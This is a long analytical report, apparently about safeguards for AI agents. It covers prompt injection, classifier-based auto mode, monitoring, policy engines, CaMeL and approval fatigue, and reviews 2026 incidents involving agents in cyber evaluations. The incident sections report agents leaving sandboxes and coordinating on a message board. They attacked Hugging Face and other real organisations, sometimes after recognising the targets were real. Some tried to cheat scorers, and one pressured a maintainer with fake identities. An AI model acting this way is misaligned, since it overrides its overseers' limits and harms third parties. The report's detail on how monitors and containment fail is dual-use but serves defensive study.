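The model makes the first decision, and a well-trained one may never propose the upload. In adversarial training, for example, developers write attacks meant to make a model misbehave and then train it to resist them. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that such training methods improved in 2025 but that attackers routinely found new attacks that worked.

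In Anthropic's figures, prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 5–6% of the time with 100 adaptive attempts. Repetition alone could explain the increase, since 100 independent attempts with a 0.1% chance each would produce at least one success nearly 10% of the time.

A developer could also write an instruction in the prompt, such as "never send files to outside sites". *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls these "Pretty Please" policies, because they guide the model but don't enforce anything. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

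The effect of such instructions also varies between models. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, planted an attacker's instructions in material that two small open models read during their tasks. With a warning in the prompt, the larger model proposed the attacker's action in 55% of runs, down from 86%, and the smaller model did so in 65%, down from 67%. Both models are much weaker than the ones companies now use as agents, so these percentages are weak evidence about Claude or GPT-6.

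Training helps least when the harmful instruction comes from the user. In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise with the planted setup instructions, Claude did what its deceived user asked in 24 of 25 runs, and only limits on access would have stopped it. The prompt remained a hazard afterwards because Anthropic's staff discussed it on Slack, which some internal agents read. After someone pointed this out, staff added a marker to the thread that would show if an agent had picked up the prompt.

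### A second model that reviews each action

Claude Code can also ask a second model to approve or block actions in place of the user, a feature called auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it works:

1. A detector scans web pages, files and other material before the agent reads them. If something looks like a planted instruction, the detector adds a warning.
2. Fixed rules allow actions that cannot change anything, such as searching files. They also allow edits inside the project folder, which the developer can review later.
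3. A classifier checks most other actions, including commands and web requests. Its first stage answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. Its second stage reasons about whatever the first stage flagged and can clear it.

The upload would reach the classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something harmful, or the material the agent has read, which could contain planted instructions that influence the classifier too. Anthropic found that adding both made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, which go beyond what the user authorised in an attempt to help.

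The disadvantage is that the classifier lacks some relevant facts. For example, the command alone does not show that the log contains customers' addresses. The classifier should still block the upload, because a request to fix the checkout page does not authorise sending files to strangers. But if the developer had also written, "Ask the payment provider if you get stuck," the classifier might treat that as permission for the upload. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user.

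Anthropic measured both kinds of error on three sets of actions.

| Set of actions | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff | Blocked 8.5% | Blocked 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Missed 6.6% | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Missed 1.8% | Missed 5.7% |

The second stage prevents about 80 wrong blocks per 1,000 ordinary actions, but it also more than doubles the number of overeager actions that get through. Together, the two stages miss about 17% of overeager actions. Because that figure comes from only 52 examples, the true miss rate for similar actions could be from about 9% to 30%.

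The miss rate also depends heavily on which actions the testers choose. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside stress test of 128 ambiguous scenarios in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked, partly because the classifier does not review every kind of action. The classifier is known to be weak when permission is unclear, so a test made up of such cases should produce a high miss rate. Neither 17% nor 81% is an estimate of how often auto mode fails in ordinary work.

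Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident much like the shop's. An upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked this and prompted the user for a decision. Anthropic has since added sending code or secrets outside to a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, even at the user's request. The policy is now stricter, but a model still has to judge whether a particular upload belongs in that category.

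The benefit of a second model depends on how good the first one is. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection scenarios, ten times each, against several models. No attack succeeded against three Claude models with auto mode on. Without it, the average attack success rate for the latest Claude models was only 0.09%, so their training accounted for nearly all of the resistance. An automatic reviewer made more difference to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reducing the attack success rate from 19% to 5.8%. But the sample is small. By the 3/n rule, 72 scenarios without a successful attack cannot rule out success in about 4% of similar ones.

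### Monitoring actions and written reasoning

A monitor follows the agent's work over a longer period, and usually alerts somebody or stops the session when something looks wrong. It may also read the agent's chain of thought, which could reveal that the shop's assistant decided to upload the log because of an instruction on a web page. The upload command alone would not show this.

OpenAI monitors all outside customers' use of GPT-6 Astra with tools, and this takes a significant amount of computing. It regards alignment as its main protection against misbehaviour, and monitoring as an additional layer that also shows where training needs to improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. It also reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour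 as its predecessor. OpenAI's other tests also suggest that Astra behaves better, but flag counts are less informative when a model's reasoning is harder to monitor.

Monitoring actions does not have this weakness. Anthropic's classifier never receives the agent's reasoning, so hiding its intentions would not help a model whose action looked harmful. A monitor that reads the reasoning could catch an agent whose individual actions look innocent. Anthropic therefore considers the two methods complementary.

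A monitor that flags a leak an hour later cannot get the shop's log back. The leak may not even look suspicious, since it can appear in the records as an ordinary authorised request. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect material before the agent reads it, although this slows the agent down.

### Fixed rules outside the model

A policy engine is a program that compares each proposed action with written rules. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) divides the process into three steps. The model proposes an action in a fixed format, a checker that contains no language model allows or denies it, and a separate program carries it out. If the checker works correctly and every action passes through it, nothing the model writes can cause a forbidden action. The model can still make bad proposals and do harm with permitted actions.

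The rules should deny any action that no rule permits, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults. Some recent designs do not follow this principle. For example, the engine in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) allows an action if none of its policies match, so a threat that nobody foresaw goes through. Rules can also conflict. The system in *Agentao* (2026), which can allow an action, deny it or ask the user, applies its hard safety checks first so that a broad permission elsewhere cannot override them.

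How well a rule works depends on what it checks. Aljumaily and colleagues built four sets of rules and tested each set on 33 versions of harmful actions that would have worked against an unprotected agent.

| Rules | What they would check about the shop's upload | Harmful versions allowed, out of 33 |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted tools | Whether the assistant may use the upload tool at all | 27 |
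| Simple checks on details | Whether the destination appears to be an approved one | 18 |
| Careful checks on details | The same, allowing for disguised addresses | 6 |
| Permissions for each task | Whether this task requires the upload, and whether the file is confidential | 1 |

They also ran the rules with the two small open models. With task permissions in place, the larger model proposed the attacker's action in 84% of runs, and the rules let 7.7% succeed. All the successes came from one task, in which the agent had permission to write a report and wrote something false in it. A permission rule can't detect this, because it allows the agent to write the report whether or not the contents are true.

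The larger model completed its legitimate work in 99% of runs, with or without strict rules. The smaller model completed more tasks with the rules (71%, compared with 50%) because they blocked its unauthorised actions. The researchers had only 13 kinds of task, so they could write suitable rules for all of them. A company whose agents do thousands of kinds of work could not easily do this.

### Who writes the rules?

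An ordinary program does a known job, so an administrator can list the files it needs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that a language model can perform almost any function, so the right permissions depend on the task. It concludes that specifying them is still an unsolved problem.

*Sapien* (2026) proposes having a language model write a new policy for every task. The model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions before the agent starts work, so a web page that the agent reads later cannot influence the policy. An enforcer then checks every action against the policy and returns any refusal to the agent, which can try something else. For the request to fix the checkout page, the policy would probably allow code edits but not uploads. Because a model writes the policy, it may contain mistakes, which the enforcer will apply consistently.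 *ToolGuardian* (2026) likewise points out that fixed rules in general give the same answer every time, whether or not it is right.

Users can also write rules in plain language, such as "never delete anything". Software then has to work out which tools delete things. Yan used Claude Sonnet 5 for this and tested it on tools whose effects people had already labelled. It failed to stop 14% of the tools in a forbidden category. Yan concluded that such a classifier is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

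### CaMeL: keeping untrusted text out of the plan

Prompt injection works because an agent reads a stranger's text and then decides what to do next. In 2023, Simon Willison proposed dividing these jobs between two models, one that plans and acts and another that reads untrusted material. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, builds on this idea and adds rules about where data may go. *CaMeLoT* (2026) and Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe the design. Suppose the developer asks the shop's assistant to send the payment provider a summary of yesterday's checkout errors:

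1. A planning model receives the request and descriptions of the available tools, but no outside text. It writes a short program that reads the log, summarises the errors, looks up the provider's support address and sends the summary there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the log's text in a variable whose contents the planning model never receives.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, writes the summary. An instruction planted in the log could distort the summary, but it cannot add a step to the program.
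4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with who may read it, and keeps track of which values depend on which others.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these tags against a policy. If the summary depends on data that only the shop's staff may read, the policy can stop the assistant from sending it to an outside address.

The separation protects the plan, but an attacker may still be able to change a value the plan uses, such as an address the quarantined model copies from a document. The tags are also needed, to protect this data.

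Aljumaily and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard set of 97, while an undefended system completed 84%. CaMeL therefore failed on about 1 in 12 of the tasks the agent could otherwise have done, in exchange for security that its designers could prove. The proof covers the plan and the data rules, so the summary could still be inaccurate.

The design makes the agent somewhat less useful. The tags record where a value came from, so a strict policy might block the error summary even if the quarantined model had left out every customer's address. The planning model also has to set out the steps in advance. It could not plan for "read the provider's reply and do what it recommends", because the steps depend on text it must not read.

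### CaMeL's successors

Companies increasingly use systems in which one agent gives work to others. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that applying CaMeL to each agent separately does not protect the whole system, because text that one agent treats as untrusted can reach another as part of its instructions. Their version, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The extra protection reduced how many tasks the agents completed, but only modestly for the most capable models. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a formal way of stating rules about the order of events, so that software can check a plan before running it.

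The results are less encouraging for agents that work through a command line. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted two rule-based defences, CaMeL and Progent, for such agents. Neither adaptation clearly reduced successful attacks, though a training-based defence did improve security. The Progent version also cut the agents' usefulness by 64–75% on three of the four models measured. The CaMeL version kept only part of the original design, and *INFUSE* limits its conclusions to its own adaptations.

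A likely reason for the difference is that a tool called "send email" has a clear meaning and a recipient that a rule can check, while a single shell command can do almost anything. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* likewise notes that current work on enforcing policies concerns agents whose tools have well-defined meanings. Coding assistants depend heavily on the command line, so a sandbox is probably a more dependable fixed limit for them than rules about individual commands.

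### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a simpler rule that applies to an agent's design. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A.** It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B.** It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C.** It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

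The rule prohibits an agent with all three from working unsupervised. To steal the shop's customer data, an attacker needs a way to reach the assistant, an assistant with access to the data, and a way to get the data out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft. If the assistant reads web pages and the error log, it may upload files only after a person or some other reliable check has approved them.

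Meta illustrates the choices with three hypothetical agents. A travel assistant searches the web and holds the user's private details, so it asks for confirmation before booking. A research assistant browses freely and fills in forms, but runs in a sandbox without access to the user's accounts. An internal coding agent can change production systems, so its developers filter out material from untrusted authors. An agent can also switch between permitted combinations. For example, it could research a fault on the web and then permanently lose its outside connection before opening the customer database.

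A developer can apply the rule before writing any policies, but the rule is coarse because it treats a public help page and an email from a known criminal as the same kind of input. Many useful agents need all three properties, and Meta acknowledges that supervision may be disruptive or ineffective for those that work in the background.

The rule addresses only prompt injection. An agent with private data and an outside connection satisfies the rule as long as its inputs are trustworthy, but it could still leak the data by mistake. A developer who counted everything the user types as trustworthy would have missed the danger in Anthropic's exercise, because the employee pasted the harmful instructions. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, and warns that a design that satisfies the rule can still fail if a user confirms a request without reading it.

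### Why people approve almost everything

The developer may have information about the upload that the model and the rule lack, such as whether the payment provider really asked for the log. Claude Code's permission requests rely on this knowledge, but users were approving about 93% of them by May 2026, according to Anthropic's data, and 97% by August.

A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, because if 97% of requests are harmless, a careful user will approve 97% of them. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work in a test environment without knowing what the study measured. In each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

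The testers also got worse during a session, catching about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as the number grows. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites earlier research that found the same effect with repeated security warnings.

Anthropic has an interest in the result, because it was making auto mode the default. The testers may also have been less careful than developers with their own projects at stake. Data from real sessions also favours auto mode. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

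Adding a tired reviewer to a good classifier helps very little. Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those, so requiring both to approve would have lowered the miss rate from 11% to 10.4%.

Many users eventually stop reviewing altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not make the effects clear. For example, a request to run a script shows the script's name but not what it will do.

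Reducing the number of requests addresses the cause more directly. Claude Code's sandbox cut requests by 84%. With that reduction, a developer who used to answer 100 requests a day would answer 16 and could give each one about six times as much attention.

### Does it help to ask better questions?

In a study of 113 participants with no background in software, Yan compared three ways of involving people. Each participant supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

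One group reviewed every action individually and blocked 59.6% of the seven. In another group, a model approved some actions and referred the rest to the participants. It referred all seven, yet the participants blocked only 53.9% of them. The last group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. This group blocked only about 40% of the seven.

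The rules failed mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which postponed the decision. When asked, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that decided on each action individually. Writing the rules may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, though the study was not designed to explain the difference. No real money or data was at stake, and some participants may have wanted the lounge pass.

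Passing a doubtful action to a person may not settle it, because reviewers make mistakes and an agent can ask again. A reviewer who catches 90% of harmful requests has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of approving at least one out of ten. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated an agent under an attacker's full control, with a person as the only safeguard, and a severe action eventually got through in every run. When the system allowed only one request per task and refused the rest automatically, a severe action got through in 17% of runs. The simulation's results depend on assumptions about how reviewers tire, but any reviewer who sometimes makes mistakes needs some limit on repeated requests.

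### When a person should decide

Human review works best for actions that are rare, irreversible and easy to understand. Reviewers become less attentive when they get too many requests. Review also delays the action, which is justified when the action cannot be undone. Reversible actions can usually go ahead without review because somebody can correct them later. A reviewer can judge an action only if the request makes its consequences clear.

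Claude Code users reject 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some users probably reject plans because they prefer a different approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangers they catch, but it suggests that they read the plans. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval requests in current products show only a raw command on a single line, while clearer presentations, such as a plan or a comparison of a file before and after a change, are less common. Experienced Claude Code users approve automatically about twice as often as new ones but also interrupt the agent more. They seem to prefer supervising the work as a whole, which requires them to notice when it goes wrong.

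Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This is consistent with its experiment, which tested one dangerous command among many routine ones, a very different situation from reviewing two database changes a week.

| | Model | Fixed rules | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Any action it reviews, including kinds that nobody foresaw | Only what the rules describe, although default denial blocks the rest | Any action the person understands, but only a few a day |
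| Predictability | Varies with the wording, the context and the model version | Same decision every time for the same input | Varies with attention, and falls during a long session |
| Cost | Computing for every action, and some wrong blocks | Writing and updating the rules, and legitimate work that they block | The person's time, and delays while the agent waits |
| Typical failure | Misjudges what the user has agreed to | Permits a harmful use that its author overlooked | Approves out of habit or without understanding |

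Fixed rules should decide wherever someone can state the limit precisely, because persuasion and fatigue do not affect them. For example, the shop could have a rule that blocks sending files with customer data to any address outside an approved list. A model is more useful for the many questions that no rule covers well, such as whether a command deletes more than the developer meant. The layers may still miss the same actions, so the shop's owner would have to test them together.

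The few remaining cases can go to a person, which is what auto mode does after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. By then the agent has repeatedly tried to do something the classifier flagged as dangerous, and the approval request should include that fact. A developer who sees only "Allow this command?" would probably approve it out of habit. A developer who reads that the assistant wants to send 4,000 customers' addresses to a site the shop has never used can call the payment provider and ask whether anyone there requested the log.

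## How did the safeguards fare in the incidents of 2026?

From July 2026, several AI developers and a government institute disclosed that agents in their tests had attacked real organisations. Most of these tests were cyber evaluations, which measure how well a model can carry out a cyberattack. Testers want to measure the model's full capability, so they usually switch off the classifiers that would block dangerous requests. Preventing harm then depends mainly on containment.

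In a failure of containment, an agent gets past a boundary that should have held it. In a failure of authority, it uses access it should not have had, which somebody gave it deliberately or by mistake. If the online shop's coding assistant broke out of its sandbox and copied the customer database, that would be a failure of containment. If the developer had left the database key in the project folder and the assistant used it, that would be a failure of authority, and a stronger sandbox would not have helped.

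### OpenAI's test environment

In the largest incident, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to be working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a weakness in software.

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes several layers. Each run had its own container with no direct internet connection. Agents installed software from Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI ran internally so that the containers did not have to contact public sites. Other controls restricted outbound traffic, and a monitoring tool checked the research network for signs of an attack.

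OpenAI ran the agents without the safeguards it uses in its products: cyber classifiers, standing instructions and a second model that reviews risky actions. It monitored some agents' chains of thought, but mainly in its internal coding work, not in research runs. Most of the attack came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

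Two kinds of isolation depended on the same Artifactory server, so a fault in it could undermine both. OpenAI relied on the server to keep the agents off the public internet. It also let many runs share the server with the same credential, although the agents were meant to be isolated from one another.

### The signals that OpenAI missed

The first warnings came two months before the attack. On 8 May, an agent in a training run tried to use Artifactory to reach the internet, which it needed to complete its task. It failed. On 12 May, another agent left a note on the server asking for a missing file. More agents found such notes and replied, which turned the server into a message board. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed one agent using the message board and some of the forbidden internet access.

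On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. OpenAI's responders traced the alert to the evaluation and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

The agents' activity brought the server down late on 4 July. This time the responders found that agents had taken control of it. The responders took it offline, removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the faulty functions and had a rebuilt server running on 6 July. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. But agents had found other faults in the same software, which let them back onto the internet just after midnight on 8 July.

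The monitoring worked on 27 June. It flagged the right activity and people correctly identified the source, but the decision that followed was a failure. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise how significant the communication between agents was, and accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The repair in July fixed the known faults but left the agents with access to the server they had already taken over.

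### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these evaluations. About 1,200 of them found a new message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 joined the attack.

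Many of these agents had seemingly impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from that group. The agents looked for a way to cheat instead. OpenAI says they were trying to find the answers online, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents believed the scorer would check whether they had obtained each answer legitimately, and they attacked a real company partly to get around this check, which OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include.

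The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but most joined in anyway. METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand took part. Copies of one model tend to make the same judgement, so using many agents provides little protection against a bad judgement.

Between 10 and 13 July, the agents used credentials that Hugging Face's users had accidentally exposed online and faults in the company's software. They ran commands on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

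Some of Hugging Face's layers did work. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent obtained a server's credentials and tried to read secrets belonging to other parts of the system, but the credentials did not permit it. *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) explains that the company's anomaly detection, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, eventually revealed the intrusion. The company cut off the agents' access on 13 July, about two days after they first ran commands on its systems. The attack took place over a weekend, which may have slowed the staff's response. Hugging Face has since arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day.

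Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the company later established that the only customer content accessed was five datasets that appeared to be related to cyber evaluations. The agents' narrow aim probably limited the damage as much as any safeguard did, because they had enough access to do much more. Many of their runs also ended early on 12 July, including those of the attack's main coordinators, and METR could not determine why.

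### How OpenAI traced the cause

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the company's research systems, where agents running a different internal model had gained administrator access. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. On 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the intrusion. OpenAI thus traced the attack 12 days after its agents reached the internet and a week after Hugging Face shut them out. Tracing it might have taken longer if other agents had not also attacked OpenAI.

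Responders also acted slowly on 19 July compared with the agents. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert, which put that tool at risk too.

### Would OpenAI's production safeguards have stopped the attack?

OpenAI says that the safeguards in its products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. It supports this with tests it ran afterwards:

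- Its cyber classifiers would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym.
- With Codex's software and standing instructions, the tendency to attack outside infrastructure could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level.
- The model that reviews Codex's actions would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested.

OpenAI calls the last two results preliminary. It also says that the chain-of-thought monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

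These results make it seem less likely that an ordinary Codex user would set off a similar attack. They are less useful for deciding how to run cyber evaluations. A classifier that blocks cyberattacks would also block the test, so testers have to replace it with another layer of defence. If a hundredfold reduction applied evenly to the 700 agents, it would still leave about seven attackers, and one agent can share what it finds with the rest.

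A flag also does nothing by itself, as the alert of 27 June showed. The claims are OpenAI's own, and the agreed scope of METR's investigation excluded how well the safeguards worked.

### Claude in Irregular's tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own cyber evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 runs. In six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

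Irregular, a security company that evaluates models for AI developers, ran the test environments. Each agent had to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional company's network. Each agent was told in its prompt that it had no internet access. Anthropic and Irregular both believed this, but a misunderstanding between them had left the connection open. The models had their usual safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic applies to its released products.

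In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website name matched the fictional target's, and obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used the credentials it collected there to get further into the company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one.

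These were failures to limit the agents' authority. The agents did not have to break through a boundary, because they already had internet access that nobody meant to give them. The written statement that they had no internet access made matters worse, because it led them to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

The safety training gave uneven protection. In all four runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real system but continued. Mythos 5 considered that its package might be a real attack, then convinced itself that it was not. The internal model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic finds this encouraging because that model was the newest, but cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

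Anthropic took roughly three months to find the earliest of these incidents, which happened in April. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything. The public package registry's security system removed the malicious package after about an hour. Anthropic says that its production safeguards would have blocked the behaviour, but does not report testing this. It also says that simpler layers of defence were missing, such as checking every network path before the tests and monitoring the logs during them.

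Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 also broke into an unnamed company during the same test at Irregular. Meta attributed this to a misconfiguration in Irregular's systems. Two competing developers thus had the same failure because they used the same contractor. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of a model accessing outside systems without permission (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*).

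### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident in late July. It ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models to compare two simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, all directed at real people or organisations on the internet.

AISI ran the agents in virtual machines, and none tried to break out. But it had given them internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. It had accepted this risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider soon enough as models improved. This was again a failure of authority, although here the testers had granted the access deliberately.

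In the most serious case, Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it in an isolated environment, which kept it from doing any harm. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being alert.

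The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed for the evaluation, which could have caught the problem up to three days earlier.

### Later cases

OpenAI had another containment failure on 20 September, after tightening its security. California's attorney general, who sued the company on 16 November, alleges that an agent left its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK, the state says that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that nothing stopped the run automatically and it continued for two more hours until people intervened. If this is accurate, detection had improved far more than the response. The complaint also cites incidents involving Australian government websites,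 the Wikimedia Foundation and others. No court has tested these allegations.

Such cases also occur outside large laboratories. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026) reports that in October an AI security tool called ARTEX left a researcher's test environment and took customer data from WorkOS, an American technology company. WorkOS found that several of its own layers of defence were missing. An old internal application was open to the internet, accepted an easily guessed credential, and did not properly limit the number of requests. The first confirmed access was on 25 October, and the tool had finished copying the data by the time an employee noticed the heavy load on 30 October. The breach affected only the company's sales and customer support systems.

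Limits on authority also failed, less visibly, in ordinary office work. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a coding assistant that needed one access token from a settings file. The file also held production passwords, and the assistant sent the whole file to an outside AI service in 10 sessions over three weeks. NordLayer, the security company that reported this, sells tools for detecting such leaks. Still, the case closely resembles the shop's, because nobody attacked the assistant and keeping the production passwords out of the file would have prevented most of the leak.

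Some suspected AI incidents had ordinary causes. After outages at Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration and JPMorgan Chase in November, the US homeland security secretary passed on a contact's suggestion that superintelligent AI might be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that a network capacity problem, a router installation and a software bug caused the outages, and that there was no evidence of malicious AI.

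| Incident | What failed or was missing | What noticed it, and when | What limited the damage | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | Isolation from the internet and between agents; action on early alerts | Hugging Face's detection, after about 2 days; OpenAI traced it after 12 | Hugging Face cut off access; the agents had a narrow aim | Containment |
| Anthropic's tests at Irregular, from April | A network limit that existed only on paper; live monitoring | Anthropic's review of old records, after roughly 3 months for the earliest | The package registry removed the malware; one model stopped | Authority, granted by mistake |
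| Meta's test at Irregular | Correct configuration of the test systems | Not public | Not public | Authority, granted by mistake |
| AISI's tests, July | Network limits, classifiers and live monitoring | General security monitoring, after up to 3 days | A maintainer refused the code; staff stopped the runs within an hour | Authority, granted on purpose |
| OpenAI's training run, 20 September | The sandbox; an automatic stop | OpenAI's monitoring, allegedly within minutes | People stopped the run, allegedly 2 hours later | Containment |
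| ARTEX and WorkOS, October | The test environment; WorkOS's access controls | A WorkOS employee, after 5 days | The breach reached only sales and support systems | Probably containment, though the way out is not public |
| Passwords sent by a coding assistant | Separation of credentials | NordLayer's tool, over 3 weeks of sessions | Not public | Authority, granted by mistake |

The cyber evaluations had a similar weakness. Testers removed the safeguards that would have interfered with the measurement and relied on containment, without adding other layers to compensate. The IAEA's rule against running a plant while a layer is missing applies directly to these evaluations. *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, a TechRadar article by a senior manager of threat hunting at the security company Forescout, makes a related point about the open connections: the technology enforced a different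 boundary from the one the instructions described.

### What can the incident records prove?

A well-documented incident proves that something can happen. The incidents of 2026 showed that agents can break out of a professionally run sandbox and coordinate an attack on another company, and that skilled teams can overlook an open network connection for months. A record can also show the order of events. OpenAI's record, for example, shows that it received alerts before the attack.

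Nobody has published how often the safeguards held, so their failure rate cannot be calculated from the records. Two disclosures do include the number of runs. Anthropic found intrusions in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500, and AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122, or about 1 in 12. These rates differ by a factor of almost 2,000 because the tasks, models and access were so different. Neither rate measures how often a working safeguard failed, since AISI had granted internet access on purpose and Anthropic's six intrusions all went through a connection left open by mistake.

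Even AISI's figure is hard to apply elsewhere. Nine of the 10 runs were among the 43 in which AISI used Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs also influenced each other. One agent left accounts and instructions for others on a public site, and later agents found and used them.

The number of disclosures is a poor guide to how common such incidents are. After the first two, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler argued that they did not establish an industry pattern. More followed, partly because people had started looking. Anthropic's earliest case had gone unnoticed since April and was found only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search. Other cases may remain unpublished. California alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but had made only 27 public. IBTimes UK reported that not all of these were successful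 attacks.

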